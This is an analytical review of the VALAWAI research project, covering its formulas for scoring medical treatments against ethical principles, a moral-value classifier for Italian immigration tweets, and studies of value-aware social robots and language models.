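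The scales are coarse too. Expected survival has only two settings, under and over 12 months, so a treatment that extends a patient's life from one month to eleven doesn't change this criterion, even though the extra months may matter greatly to the patient.

### An equation for autonomy

Autonomy works differently, because a doctor can violate it even if the patient ends up healthier. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore define it through norms that the doctor should follow, again with the help of the three doctors:

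1. Staff must inform the patient about the implications of receiving and not receiving a treatment, unless the patient prefers not to know.
2. Staff must respect the patient's wishes about treatment.
3. Nobody may coerce or persuade the patient to accept or reject a treatment.

The medical team decides whether each norm was satisfied (1) or broken (0), since this depends on conversations and consent forms that a program would struggle to interpret. The suggested formula is a weighted sum:

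Autonomy = w₁ × (norm 1) + w₂ × (norm 2) + w₃ × (norm 3)

Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A patient receives full information and the doctor follows the patient's stated wishes, but the family has pressured the patient into agreeing. The treatment scores 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.

A score of 0.7 looks like a pass, which is odd for a decision made under pressure. It also conflicts with the researchers' account of autonomy as a duty, which makes some actions, such as misinforming a patient, unacceptable under any circumstances. A weighted sum allows good information to make up for coercion. Multiplying the three numbers would avoid this, because a single broken norm would make the result 0.

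With positive weights, the weighted sum can't produce a negative score either. A doctor who broke all three norms would get 0, which the interface displays as neutral. Rescaling the result would fix this, for instance by doubling it and subtracting 1, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4.

There is a larger gap between the norms and the data. The study design turns the norms into three yes-or-no variables: whether the patient understands the instructions, whether staff have informed the patient about the possible treatments, and whether the patient's decision is independent. None of them covers the second norm. If a patient understands everything, freely refuses an operation and is operated on anyway, all three variables equal 1 and the treatment gets the highest score for autonomy. The software's patient record likewise has fields for competence, information, coercion and whether the patient has left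 advance directives, but none for what the patient wants.

It is unclear whether the software uses the formula. VALAWAI's page *Treatment autonomy valuator* contains no equation. Much of it duplicates the page for the NIT Protocol Manager, including a statement that the component checks whether treatments follow the NIT protocol, and the default rules file is called "nit-protocol". The developers may have copied the page and forgotten to adapt it, but a hospital could not work out from it what an autonomy score means.

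### A score for justice without a definition

The researchers found no norms or variables for justice. Justice is the only one of the four principles that by its nature involves third parties. Judging whether a treatment is just requires knowing, among other things, how the hospital has treated similar patients. Justice can also cover access to resources, discrimination, and holding people and institutions responsible for their decisions.

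The toolbox nevertheless has a justice component, which according to VALAWAI calculates "the justice value associated with a specific treatment applied to a patient". The public description does not include the method. The component probably receives the same message as the NIT Protocol Manager, since the same web page supplies both. That message contains one patient's condition, a list of actions and an expected result. With only this information, the component could compute a number but couldn't compare the patient with anyone else, which the researchers say justice requires.

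Until someone explains the calculation, a doctor should ignore the justice bar. It might be better to leave it out of the chart, or to mark it UNKNOWN as the protocol check does, because a bar of the same size and style as the other three makes it look as if someone has measured justice.

### Asking clinicians to judge cases

The researchers first tried to obtain the equations through long discussions with the three doctors from Hospital del Mar, held over several months in 2023 and 2024. These produced the criteria and the norms for autonomy, but the process was slow, and any equation would have reflected the views of only three people. They therefore designed a questionnaire, reasoning that clinicians find it easier to say whether a concrete treatment promotes a value than to define the value.

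Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues planned the study in four stages:

1. Five medical professionals each review 15 real cases, 75 in total. They pick out those in which values might conflict, and note which actions and criteria are responsible.
2. The researchers vary the relevant criteria in these cases to create about 150 realistic synthetic ones.
3. Ten doctors and nurses from various departments each receive 15 of the synthetic cases, with a diagnosis and a proposed action, and predict how the patient's condition will change.
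4. The same ten people each judge 45 cases that they have not seen before. Each case now includes the predicted change but no diagnosis. For each principle, they answer that the action promotes it, demotes it or does not affect it, or that they don't know.

Three people judge each case in the last stage, which gives 450 judgements of cases and up to 1,800 answers about principles. That is a decent amount of data from ten busy people. The focus on conflicts is also sensible, since a case in which every principle supports the same decision reveals little about how the principles differ.

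The study hides the diagnosis because the researchers and the doctors they worked with hypothesized that it is irrelevant to the values a treatment serves once the patient's condition is known. The study cannot really test this, because a clinician who would judge a treatment differently for cancer than for heart failure never learns which disease the patient has. Showing the diagnosis to half of the participants would be a better test.

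More importantly, no patients take part, although Osman argues that learning what a value means should involve the relevant stakeholders. Clinicians' expertise may justify leaving patients out when defining beneficence. But autonomy exists largely to protect patients from having clinicians decide for them, so a definition that comes only from clinicians is suspect, even if it fits their answers well.

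The body of the paper describes plans to recruit the ten participants and a target of 150 cases, but it reports no answers and no learned equation. The abstract nevertheless includes the words "we conduct a user study", and the conclusion describes the study in the past tense. Osman still called the study "ongoing" in December 2025, so any results would have to be later.

The researchers hope to repeat the study in other departments, hospitals and countries to see whether clinicians there understand the principles differently. To make this easier, they have begun to generate synthetic cases with ChatGPT. They call the work promising but still want experts to guide it.

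### A search that could find the answer in the question

Once the answers are in, a program is supposed to find the equation that fits them best. It uses an evolutionary search, much like the one that Montes and Sierra ran on tax codes. The candidate formulas combine the patient variables and whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program looks for the formula with the highest value of:

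Fit − λ × (number of operations)

Fit measures how closely the formula's predictions match the clinicians' answers, coded as 1 for promoted, 0 for unaffected and −1 for demoted. The researchers suggest basing it on the average error, made negative so that smaller errors give higher scores. λ sets the penalty for complexity. Suppose one formula has an average error of 0.30 and three operations, and another has an error of 0.25 and nine operations. If λ is 0.01, the first scores −0.33 and the second −0.34, so the simpler formula ranks higher. If λ is 0.001, the second ranks higher, with −0.259 against −0.303. The penalty is useful because short formulas are easier for doctors to read and less likely to fit chance patterns in a small data set.

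The published version of the search mistakenly includes the clinician's own answer among the terms a formula may use. A program that followed it literally could therefore propose the formula "alignment = the clinician's answer", which has no errors and no operations, and so gets the maximum score of 0. No formula about the patient's condition could score higher. But this formula would be useless for a new treatment, where the doctor wants the alignment score because no panel of clinicians has given an answer.

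This is probably a slip in the notation, since the procedure makes sense once the result is removed from the inputs. But it appears in the general definition, the lists of variables for particular principles, and the grammar for building formulas. Osman later describes the search only in words, without repeating or correcting the mistake. The code or a published equation would settle the question.

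Even with the answer removed, the search is limited because it doesn't yet include the maximum and minimum functions, which the researchers may add later. These functions are the natural way to separate gains from losses, as the surgery case requires. Ordinary arithmetic can imitate them only with longer formulas, which the penalty discourages.

The equation can also hide disagreement between clinicians. If two think that a treatment promotes autonomy and the third thinks it demotes it, the prediction with the smallest average error is "promotes", so a doctor who uses the tool does not learn that a colleague objected. The researchers' method would let them fit a separate equation to each participant instead, but each equation would be based on only 45 cases.

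For autonomy, a search may be unnecessary because three yes-or-no variables have only eight combinations. The researchers could list all eight in a table and report what clinicians said about each. The table would be easier to read than a formula and would also show how much the clinicians disagreed.

The position paper considers another approach, in which a machine-learning model predicts from past judgements whether an action promotes a value in a given situation. This would not need an explicit equation, but the researchers expect a shortage of data to be one of the main obstacles.

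### From single treatments to whole protocols

The team also wants to help hospital managers decide when to change a protocol. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat a protocol as a set of norms, and derive the score of each norm from the score of the action it governs:

- If an action promotes a value, a norm that permits it gets a positive score, a norm that requires it gets at least as high a score, and a norm that forbids it gets a negative one.
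- If an action demotes a value, the signs are reversed. Forbidding it is good, permitting it is bad, and requiring it is at least as bad.
- If an action does not affect a value, all three norms get 0.

For example, if CPR would do a very frail patient more harm than good, the ban on CPR at level 4 gets a positive score for non-maleficence. These conditions fix only the sign and order of the scores, so somebody still has to choose their size.

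The protocol's score is then some combination of its norms' scores. The researchers leave the method of combining them to future work, but the choice can greatly change the result. If a protocol has nine norms that score 0.3 and one that scores −1, the average is a mildly positive 0.17, which hides the one terrible norm. Taking the lowest score would expose that norm but ignore the other nine.

Scoring norms one at a time also leaves out how treatments follow on from each other. A blood transfusion may do little good by itself but make an operation possible a week later. Osman proposes using a multi-objective Markov decision process, which could take account of this. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in one of several states, and each action earns a reward and leads to other states with certain probabilities. The multi-objective version has a separate reward for each goal.

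For the NIT, the states would presumably be patients' conditions, the actions treatments, and the rewards scores for the four principles. The protocol would determine which treatments are available in each state. The program could follow many patients through the model to estimate how the protocol does on each principle over a whole course of care. If the present protocol scored 0.4 for beneficence and −0.3 for non-maleficence, and a stricter one scored 0.2 and 0.1, neither would be better on both. The hospital's managers would still have to choose, but with a clearer idea of the trade-off.

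This part of the tool appears to be a plan. Osman devotes one sentence to it and gives no states, probabilities or results, and none of the toolbox's twenty components implements it. The data would be hard to obtain. The 13 patient criteria allow about 3.9 million combinations. A model that tracked only survival, frailty, functional independence and discomfort would still have 90 possible conditions. Combined with the 11 types of action on the hospital's list, these make 990 pairs of condition and action, and the model needs the probability of every outcome for each pair. The clinician study would collect 150 predictions, each a single expected outcome from one person. Hospital records could in principle supply the rest, but the researchers report that much of the relevant information is not digitised or is known only to staff.

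## What did the project deliver for social media moderation?

The Sony team delivered a model that labels the moral concerns in Italian tweets about immigration, studies of political debate that use those labels, a component that scores how well a post suits a user, and a prototype website for analysing public debate. These tools measure what people post, but none of them removes a post, demotes it or warns its writer. The EIC nevertheless describes the social media work on its project page as support for moderation through guardrails, behaviour monitoring and the promotion of ethical conduct.

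### Five kinds of moral concern

The team sorts posts using moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns, each with a positive and a negative pole. The examples below paraphrase tweets that Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues labelled by hand in *The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate*.

| Foundation | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Looking after others and not hurting them | People come first, whether or not they are Christian |
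| Fairness/cheating | Equality, and not exploiting others | Aren't unemployment, health and education the real emergencies? |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Putting one's own group first | A dinghy with 70 migrants is in Maltese waters. Will they be sent to Italy again? |
| Authority/subversion | Respect for authority and tradition | Politicians who talk tough at home obey a foreign leader who rejects our constitution |
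| Purity/degradation | Keeping sacred things, including the body, uncontaminated | Iran tortures political prisoners and denies them medical care |

Many readers would put the last tweet under care/harm, which gives an idea of how hard the labelling is.

Researchers also disagree about the theory. In their slides, Prevedello and colleagues describe the foundations as innate, universal and independent of social background. Stranisci and colleagues describe them as partly innate and partly the product of culture and experience, and do not regard the list of five as final. The Sony team's website design includes a sixth pair, liberty/oppression, but the team's model has no label for it.

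A foundation indicates which value a post appeals to, but not whether the post serves that value. If one flatmate writes "you never do your share of the washing-up" and another replies "the rota has always been fair", both messages fall under fairness/cheating, even though the flatmates disagree. The alignment formula from the project's work on norms is meant to calculate who is right, but the social media model only detects that the quarrel is about fairness.

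### Training a model on labels that people dispute

According to VALAWAI's *MFT Values Detection*, the model is a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT that was further trained on 1,724 tweets. It gives each tweet two labels. The first is one of the five foundations or "no moral". The second is the focus, which is "prescriptive" if the tweet highlights a virtue, "prohibitive" if it blames someone for bad behaviour, and "no focus" otherwise.

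Stranisci and colleagues collected the 1,724 tweets before VALAWAI began. They started with users who had put #facciamorete, a hashtag against discrimination, in their name or profile. From these users' tweets between January 2019 and June 2020, they kept replies that contained keywords about Roma, migrants, and ethnic and religious minorities. They then retrieved the tweets the users had replied to, which gave 862 pairs.

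Nine students aged 22 to 27 did most of the labelling, with at least three people per tweet. The annotators often disagreed, and two experienced researchers settled the disagreements. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the moral foundation, kappa was 0.32 on the opening tweets and only 0.17 on the replies. One annotator chose loyalty/betrayal more than twice as often as the others.

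Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because one tweet can appeal to several foundations, but the labelling scheme allows only one answer. In one example, the writer complains that Italians have to declare their address and bank balance and pay every cent of their taxes, while Roma do not. The tweet could be labelled loyalty, because it sets Italians against outsiders, or authority, because it demands respect for the law.

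Prevedello and colleagues call the model "very accurate" in their slides but give no number. Neither the component's documentation nor the model card, a short description that VALAWAI published with the model, includes one. Later work by the Sony team refers readers to the model's original paper for its scores. Those scores can only measure agreement with the labels. For example, if three students disagree about a tweet and a researcher picks loyalty, a model that also picks loyalty counts as correct.

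The way the tweets were collected is a bigger worry. Every reply comes from a user who publicly opposes discrimination, while many of the opening tweets come from their opponents. Among the pairs on which annotators agreed, 78% of opening tweets that appealed to loyalty drew an attack. The most distinctive words include "tolleranzazero" (zero tolerance) and "buonisti" (do-gooders) in loyalty tweets, and "restiamoumani" (let's stay human) in care tweets. A model could therefore get many labels right by recognising each political camp's slogans.

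The labels can also mislead moderators. One tweet in the collection calls for the death penalty for all Muslims. Stranisci and colleagues label it care/harm with a prescriptive focus, because it recommends violating the principle of care. A plea to rescue people from drowning could well get the same two labels, so a moderator who relied on them could not tell the two apart. The scheme does work for its original purpose, which was to study how people express moral concerns.

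The model is also limited to immigration. Stranisci and colleagues warn that moral language in one field hardly generalises to others, so a moderator of a football forum would need new labelled data. The Sony team has tried a more general method, which looks for "frames", typical situations words evoke, such as one person helping another. The team's *Adversarial Behaviour in Moral Value Expression* (Prevedello, Verheyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how hostility relates to moral language in English tweets. The slides report high specificity but low sensitivity for frames, so the method rarely flags a moral concern where there is none but misses many real ones. It also covers only a few values so far.

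### Do moral tweets reveal finer political camps?

The team then used its model to label a much larger collection of over 175,000 Italian tweets about immigration, and added toxicity scores and ratings of the sources' reliability. *Moral Values in Social Media for Disinformation and Hate Speech Analysis* (Brugnoli, Gravino and Prevedello, 2024) reports significant relations between moral content, unreliable sources, engagement and toxicity.

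In *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media*, Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues used the same tweets to map political camps. The data cover 516 accounts from 2018 to 2022: 403 reliable news outlets, 76 questionable ones and 37 parties or politicians. They posted 175,938 tweets, which other users retweeted 1,684,252 times. The 37 political accounts attracted 58% of the retweets.

The researchers treated a retweet as an endorsement and grouped the accounts by who retweeted them:

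1. For each pair of accounts, they multiplied the number of times a user had retweeted one by the number of times the same user had retweeted the other, and added up the results for all users. If one user retweeted the first account twice and the second three times, and another user retweeted each once, the link has a strength of 6 + 1 = 7.
2. They adjusted each link for the total retweet activity of the two accounts, so that popular accounts would not appear close to everyone.
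3. They used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of accounts with stronger links to each other than to the rest. They ran it 1,000 times with the accounts in different orders and kept the best result.
4. They named each group after the politics of its members, and assigned ordinary users to groups according to whom they retweeted.
5. They repeated the procedure using only tweets that the model had labelled as moral.

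The map built from all tweets showed two big political blocs and a few unaligned news sources. When the map used only moral tweets, the far left separated from the left, and the Five Star Movement, a populist party, separated from the right. This is a more realistic picture of Italian politics, since the Five Star Movement governed with the right-wing League until 2019 and then with the centre-left.

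Brugnoli and colleagues conclude that a language model aware of moral values detects communities more accurately. Their method does separate users into finer groups, but they have not shown that moral content is the cause. Dropping the non-moral tweets also leaves less data, and a smaller network may split into more groups for that reason alone. The obvious control is a random sample of tweets the same size as the moral set. Another would be a sample of equally partisan tweets with no moral label, in case the model is detecting slogans rather than moral values.

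The researchers measured how far each of the finer camps falls inside a single broader one, and compared this with 10,000 random shuffles of the accounts. This comparison can show that the second map subdivides the first, but not that a map based on other tweets would have been any worse.

They also judged accuracy by eye. With 37 political accounts whose parties are known, they could have calculated how often each method groups members of the same party together and given readers a number to check.

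The study's other main result is that the camps have different moral profiles. The researchers calculated how often each account tweeted or retweeted messages expressing each moral foundation, compared this with the average account, and converted the results into five numbers that add up to 1. The number for care/harm is low on the right, and the numbers for loyalty and authority are low on the far left, left and centre. Because the profiles are relative to the average, an account with a low number for care may still talk about it often, but less than others do.

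For ordinary users, the method itself produces some of this pattern, because it uses their retweets to determine both their camp and their moral profile. Anyone who mostly retweets politicians who talk about loyalty will end up in those politicians' camp with a profile high in loyalty. Comparing what users in each camp write themselves would be a stronger test.

The statistical test is also flawed. Brugnoli and colleagues used a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which checks whether groups differ on several measures at once, and reported extremely significant differences. The test requires that no measure can be calculated exactly from the others, but here any four of the five numbers determine the fifth. The published results show signs of trouble, including a test statistic of about −176 quadrillion for a quantity that cannot be negative. That figure is from a line of the results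 that does not compare the camps, and the differences between camps would probably remain in a corrected test. But the exact figures won't be reliable until someone reruns the test with four of the numbers.

### One post, from text to score

The toolbox contains a chain of four components for Twitter posts. Suppose the tweet about the dinghy in Maltese waters enters it:

1. Text Preprocessing, a C0 component, prepares the text for analysis.
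2. Topic Detection Model, also in C0, extracts the topics, according to VALAWAI. These might be migration and the coastguard.
3. MFT Values Detection, which VALAWAI places in C2, estimates which foundations the tweet expresses. Suppose the result is 0.8 for loyalty and 0.2 for care.
4. Moral-Topic Similarity, which VALAWAI places in C1, compares the topics and foundations with a user's preferences and returns a score from 0 to 1.

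VALAWAI's *Moral-topic similarity* gives the formula for the last step. Without the optional noise, it is:

Score = λ × (moral similarity) + (1 − λ) × (topic similarity)

Both similarities are cosines, which measure how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match. A cosine of 1 means the proportions are identical, and 0 means the lists have nothing in common. λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the balance between the two similarities.

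Suppose two users are equally interested in the topic, with a topic similarity of 0.9, and λ is 0.5. The first user's moral preferences are 0.8 for loyalty and 0.2 for care, the same as the tweet's, so the moral similarity is 1 and the score is 0.95. The second user's preferences are the reverse, so the moral similarity is 0.47 and the score is 0.69. If a program ranked posts by score, the tweet would appear higher in the first user's feed.

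According to the documentation, a larger λ gives more weight to topics, but in the formula it gives more weight to moral values. A developer who set λ to 0.9 to make topics dominate would give the second user a score of 0.51 instead of the intended 0.86.

Developers can also add an adjustable amount of random noise to the tweet's topics and foundations. At very high settings, the tweet's content hardly affects the score. Researchers can use the noise to see how much a ranking would change if the detectors made mistakes.

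The score also depends on preferences that someone has to enter before the program starts, as the component does not yet learn what a real person values. VALAWAI considers entering them in advance ideal for simulations, where researchers want full control over their imaginary users, and suggests that a later version could infer preferences from the behaviour of similar users.

The chain ends with the score. The toolbox has components that fetch and send emails, but none that fetches tweets, reorders a feed or hides a post. A developer could add these to make a simple recommender system, but moderation would require something more, because the score measures how well a post suits one user. Moderators have to decide whether a post is acceptable in a community, and even a threat can score highly if it suits the user reading it.

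### The observatory and the plug-in

The project promised two applications for the public. The first is the observatory, which VALAWAI's *Social media* describes as a website for news professionals and monitoring authorities. Users would choose a period, a topic and keywords, and the site would group and summarise the matching news items by style, meaning and moral content. The second is a plug-in that would show ordinary users how a post about the news fits into the wider debate.

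The observatory exists at least as a prototype, which Prevedello and colleagues presented in February 2025. It combined moral labels, keywords, clustering and an analysis of toxicity. The deliverables listed on CORDIS also include the release of an internet platform and a software library for visualising moral markers. The description of that deliverable doesn't give visitor numbers or name any newsroom or authority that uses it.

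The plug-in was the only part of the Sony team's plan that would have reached people while they were using social media. It was still future work in February 2025, does not appear among the deliverables on CORDIS, and does not seem to have been publicly released.

In the team's sketches, the plug-in shows a "moral match" beside each post and links to other viewpoints. The match is supposed to make users more aware of their moral choices and to add "friction" to "misaligned actions", presumably by making people pause before they share something at odds with their values. This might help someone about to share an angry post on impulse. But users cannot tell from a low match whether a post is cruel, false or simply about loyalty, and a person whose values are hostile to outsiders would meet no friction when sharing a hostile post.

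The moral detection model is the easiest part for others to reuse. Its weights are free to download from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, under the same licence as most of the toolbox. The model is listed there as brema76's *moral_immigration_it*, and its page had no likes in April 2025. That is weak evidence of low use, since people can download a model without liking it.

### Learning a community's own rules

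In separate work at IIIA that is closer to moderation, Thiago Freitas dos Santos, Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer study how a program can learn what an online community counts as a violation of its norms. CORDIS lists four of their papers from 2023 and 2024 among the project's publications. Two are about learning and understanding violations, one of them using a program that keeps learning over time. A third, with two more co-authors, is about learning across communities as the meaning of a violation changes. The fourth is about how people perceive offensive sentences when a program explains its assessment.

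This approach starts from a community's own rules instead of five foundations that are supposed to apply to everyone. That suits moderation better, because a comedy forum may welcome insults that would get someone banned from a support group for teenagers.

A new community has few examples for a program to learn from. The cross-community work uses adapters, small sets of additional weights that engineers insert into a large language model. They can train only the adapter on the new task, which takes far less computing than retraining the whole model. What the program has learned in one community can then serve as a starting point in another.

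Such a program could serve as the second hate-speech detector in the architecture guide's example, the one that incorporates users' feedback. But none of the toolbox's twenty components learns to recognize norm violations, so the project's most relevant research on moderation is not part of the software that was supposed to demonstrate its ideas.

The architecture would also need to address a risk of learning from members. If most members of a forum dislike foreigners and report anyone who defends them, the program will learn to treat defending foreigners as a violation. A C2 component could detect this by checking the learned norm against a value such as fairness, provided that someone other than the forum's majority had defined fairness.

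Psychologists working with the project have studied a related problem, the spread of political misinformation. The publications on CORDIS include work by Clara Pretus, one of the researchers behind the contractualist robot Sweepy, and colleagues on why devoted partisans share misinformation and resist fact-checking. Another of their papers is about scaling up crowdsourced interventions, in which many ordinary users contribute to an assessment. This research concerns how people respond to false posts, which the Sony team's moral labels do not address. The toolbox has no component for crowdsourced assessments, although they would be a natural input for a C2 component.

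### Feeds that people can set for themselves

Researchers outside VALAWAI have gone further in building values into a working feed. At CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, one group presented a ranking method based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory describes a broad set of values, some of which support each other while others conflict. Users give each value a weight, and a program ranks posts by combining these weights with its estimates of how strongly each post expresses each value.

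This method resembles VALAWAI's similarity score, since both compare the values in a post with those of a user. The main difference is that the outside group tested its method on people. Its controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, showed that users can use the controls to shape a feed around the values they choose. A developer supplies the preferences for VALAWAI's component, and the project has reported no experiment in which people used it.

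User-set weights also handle dislikes better. Another group's browser extension for X offers 78 values, and users can move each one up or down in their own feed in real time. VALAWAI's score gives users no good way to ask to see less of something. They can set a preference to zero, but a negative preference could push the score below zero, outside the range that the documentation specifies.

The outside work also has limits. It shows that people can control a feed, but not that they will become less hostile or better informed. Letting each user choose also does not solve the problem of moderation, because someone can choose a feed full of contempt for a minority. But the work does answer whether people can express their values in a form that a program can use, a question that applies to any value-aware feed.

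### Could moral matching narrow what people see?

A program that recommends posts that share a user's moral concerns may hide opposing views. This is likely given Brugnoli and colleagues' finding that political camps differ in their moral profiles, since a post that matches a user's profile will usually come from the user's own camp. In the dinghy example, a tweet that treats migrants as a burden on Italy scores higher for the user who cares most about loyalty, so the user who cares most about harm is less likely to see it.

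The consortium wants to use moral similarity for the opposite purpose, to recommend content from the other side that is close to the user's moral profile. It argues in its progress report on CORDIS that the clustering result will make this possible. Prevedello and colleagues describe the aim as finding posts from outside the user's group that are likely to lead to a positive interaction. The program would first look for posts from other camps and then choose those that fit the user's morals.

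Stranisci and colleagues found a few tweets that could play this role because they argue against immigration on grounds of care. One blames deaths at sea on people who encourage smugglers. A user who wants to protect migrants might reject its conclusion but recognise the concern behind it, and would probably find this tweet easier to discuss than one about betraying Italians.

However, such tweets are rare. Stranisci and colleagues report that tweets appealing to care almost always support immigration. The program would have few posts to choose from, and these would give an unrepresentative picture of immigration's opponents, many of whom talk about loyalty instead of saving lives.

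The labels could also lead the program to recommend hateful tweets. The tweet that demands death for all Muslims is labelled care/harm and comes from the side opposed to migrants, so a program that relied on moral similarity alone would rank it highly for a supporter of migrants. The program would need a separate toxicity filter, which the team could build from the scores it already calculates for the observatory.

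The released component cannot carry out the plan because its formula does not include a post's political camp. It currently favours posts that resemble the user. A developer would have to add the camps from the clustering study, exclude posts from the user's own camp, and score the rest.

The consortium has published no experiment testing whether this would bring people together. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning users to see posts from the other side that match their morals, posts from the other side chosen at random, or their usual feed. They could then compare how often users in each group reply with hostility and how they regard their opponents some weeks later.

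## Did the project build a robot that acts on values?

By early 2026, researchers at Ghent University had built a robot that looks around a living room and decides whether vacuuming would bother anyone. It is the closest VALAWAI came to a robot that acts on values, though its builders reported only three situations in one room. The project's main scenario, a home robot that can keep a secret, is further from being built. The toolbox contains a component that could make a robot more discreet, but no public study seems to have tested whether it does.

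### What discretion requires

VALAWAI's *Social robots* describes a robot that has lived with a family for some time. It knows the residents, their relationships, the layout of the home and what goes on there. When someone asks a question, it has to decide whether to share all, some or none of what it knows.

Suppose one flatmate has told the robot about an appointment at a clinic on Thursday, and a visitor asks where that flatmate will be. To be discreet, the robot would have to work out:

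- Who is asking, and who else can hear the answer.
- Whom the information concerns, and whether that person has agreed to share it.
- What the visitor already knows. A friend who is driving the flatmate to the clinic can hear about it.
- How the people are related. A partner, a landlord and an employer have different claims to an answer.
- What would happen if it told or kept quiet. If the flatmate collapses, a paramedic should hear about the clinic.
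- What an evasive answer gives away. "I can't discuss medical matters" tells the visitor most of the secret.

The plan covers several of these. The robot is supposed to assess the consequences of sharing information, consider who would receive it, and rephrase or withhold sensitive details. A C2 component would check replies against stored values. But VALAWAI assumes that the robot is already familiar with everyone in the home and their relationships, so the plan doesn't cover how the robot would learn this.

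The plan also uses "typical behaviour as implemented by the rules in the system" as its standard for confidentiality. A robot that followed such rules could usually be discreet without representing why discretion matters. It would not help the paramedic unless someone had written a rule for emergencies.

Knowing who is speaking is at least partly a solved problem. *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation* (2025) describes a system that lets the Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, talk with two people at once. To tell who is speaking, the system combines the direction of each voice with face tracking and a program that works out who spoke when.

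### What people wanted and feared

Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme of Ghent did most of the project's robot research, partly with colleagues at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia. They began with focus groups of potential users, which they described in *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023). The 17 participants were volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29. They placed household tasks on a floor plan, designed value-aware robots, discussed what could go wrong, and wrote an imaginary tweet about living with such a robot.

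For nine of the twelve designs, the participants wanted the robot to obey an administrator or owner if orders conflicted. Two groups expected it to infer whom to obey from the family hierarchy, and two suggested that it should freeze. One participant suggested that if one person tells the robot to clean the table and another tells it not to, it should ask why. It might then learn that the second person wants another glass of water, and could decide based on that reason instead of rank.

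The participants' biggest fear was that the robot would break its rules and hurt someone. Privacy came second, and they repeatedly asked that the robot do all its computing at home and send no data to outside services. Still, 12 of the 17 tweets were positive, and eight were about coming home to find the house in order and dinner ready.

Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and are therefore unconcerned. The study isn't well suited to showing this. Participants did say that a robot should know what to keep secret, but the facilitator had introduced value awareness with the example of a robot that knows what it may tell guests, and later asked them to consider discretion and privacy, so it is impossible to tell how many would have raised the issue unprompted. No participant was over 29, so the study also provides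 little evidence about what older people want.

In a later, broader study, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed research on robots in healthcare, education and private homes and held two focus groups with experts in the ethics of technology. *Values in Social Robots*, by Abbo and Belpaeme, reports that the review found 26 recurring concerns and groups them under eight values, including privacy, dignity, autonomy and equity. The concerns include people's attachment to robotic companions and the fear that robots will replace human contact.

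### A Furhat with live vision

A discreet robot also has to notice what is going on around it. In *I Was Blind but Now I See*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) connected a Furhat robot to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and added images from the robot's camera to the prompt, the input from which the model generates a reply.

The camera supplies one image every five seconds. Images make a prompt long and slow to process, so once it contains four, the program has a language model briefly describe up to three consecutive images, using the conversation so far as context, and replaces them with the description. At least one image always remains, so the robot keeps a view of the present. GPT-4 is instructed to play a friendly child because this reduced disclaimers about what the model can do.

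Abbo and Belpaeme report six conversations, one in a laboratory and five in a home. In the laboratory, the robot apparently noticed the dark windows and advised the user not to work too late. In a kitchen, a user asked for help with "this", and the robot explained how to use the coffee machine. When a person lying on a bathroom floor asked for help, the robot recognised that something was wrong and offered advice, though in an oddly calm voice.

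These are demonstrations, and the researchers say a rigorous evaluation still has to follow. Replies took about a second in the morning but up to seven seconds later in the day, probably because OpenAI's servers were busier. The robot also had no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not keep a secret from one conversation to the next. Other researchers have cited the system in *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), which is also about adding vision to robot dialogue.

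### Do language models have good manners?

A robot that used a language model to choose its words would depend on the model's sense of what is proper. For *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues wrote 20 short scenarios about life at home, some of them about discretion. In one, a guest asks whether there is a safe in the house. Five models each gave three answers to every scenario, and three people each gave one. In June 2023, people rated the answers from 1 to 10 on how much sense each made and how far they agreed with it. After the researchers excluded those who failed a control question, 222 raters remained.

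| Source of answers | Makes sense | Rater agrees | Raters who preferred the model to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 8.19 | 30 of 37 |
| PaLM-2 | 8.87 | 8.23 | 28 of 40 |
| People | 8.72 | 7.67 | |
| GPT-3 | 8.55 | 7.93 | 22 of 30 |
| LLaMA-2 | 6.54 | 5.25 | 7 of 41 |
| BLOOM | 6.27 | 4.65 | 4 of 34 |

The models responded very differently when a guest asked about the family's finances. GPT-4 politely declined to answer because the matter was private. BLOOM told the guest that the family was known as one of the most financially distressed in the neighbourhood, and LLaMA-2 slapped him on the nose. One of the people would have answered "I don't know", which protects the secret but may well be a lie.

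Abbo and colleagues conclude that the three best models performed on par with humans, but the human benchmark consists of three people. One of them, a 67-year-old man, wanted to take a child's side against the mother in an argument over a snack, and the researchers suspect he wanted to spoil the child.

The agreement score also comes from strangers, so it measures whether an answer fits common ideas of good behaviour rather than the values of the household concerned. A family that jokes openly about its debts might find GPT-4's refusal stuffy. A robot with conventional manners would behave acceptably on most visits, but value awareness, as Osman defines it, includes identifying what the particular household cares about.

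The scenarios were also easier than real life because each one gave the model the relevant facts in a sentence or two. A robot would first have to work out that the speaker is a guest and that the question is about money.

### What needs attention in this picture?

In the next study, the models had to find the relevant facts themselves. For *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) generated 12 pictures of domestic scenes, such as a child crying alone and a pot boiling over. Two, including one of a cat asleep in the sun, were controls that should not raise any values. Fourteen researchers and professors named the relevant element in each picture, and their most common answer became the standard. In May 2024 the team gave the same pictures to GPT-4o and four versions of LLaVA, a family of models that users can run on their own computers.

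The largest LLaVA model, with 34 billion parameters, matched the standard in 42% of its answers. The two LLaVA versions built on the language model Vicuna reached 36% and 33%, GPT-4o reached 33%, and the LLaVA version built on Mistral reached 14%. The differences between models were not statistically significant. In the worst case, a model shown a man crying in the shower produced an answer about the importance of keeping the bathroom clean.

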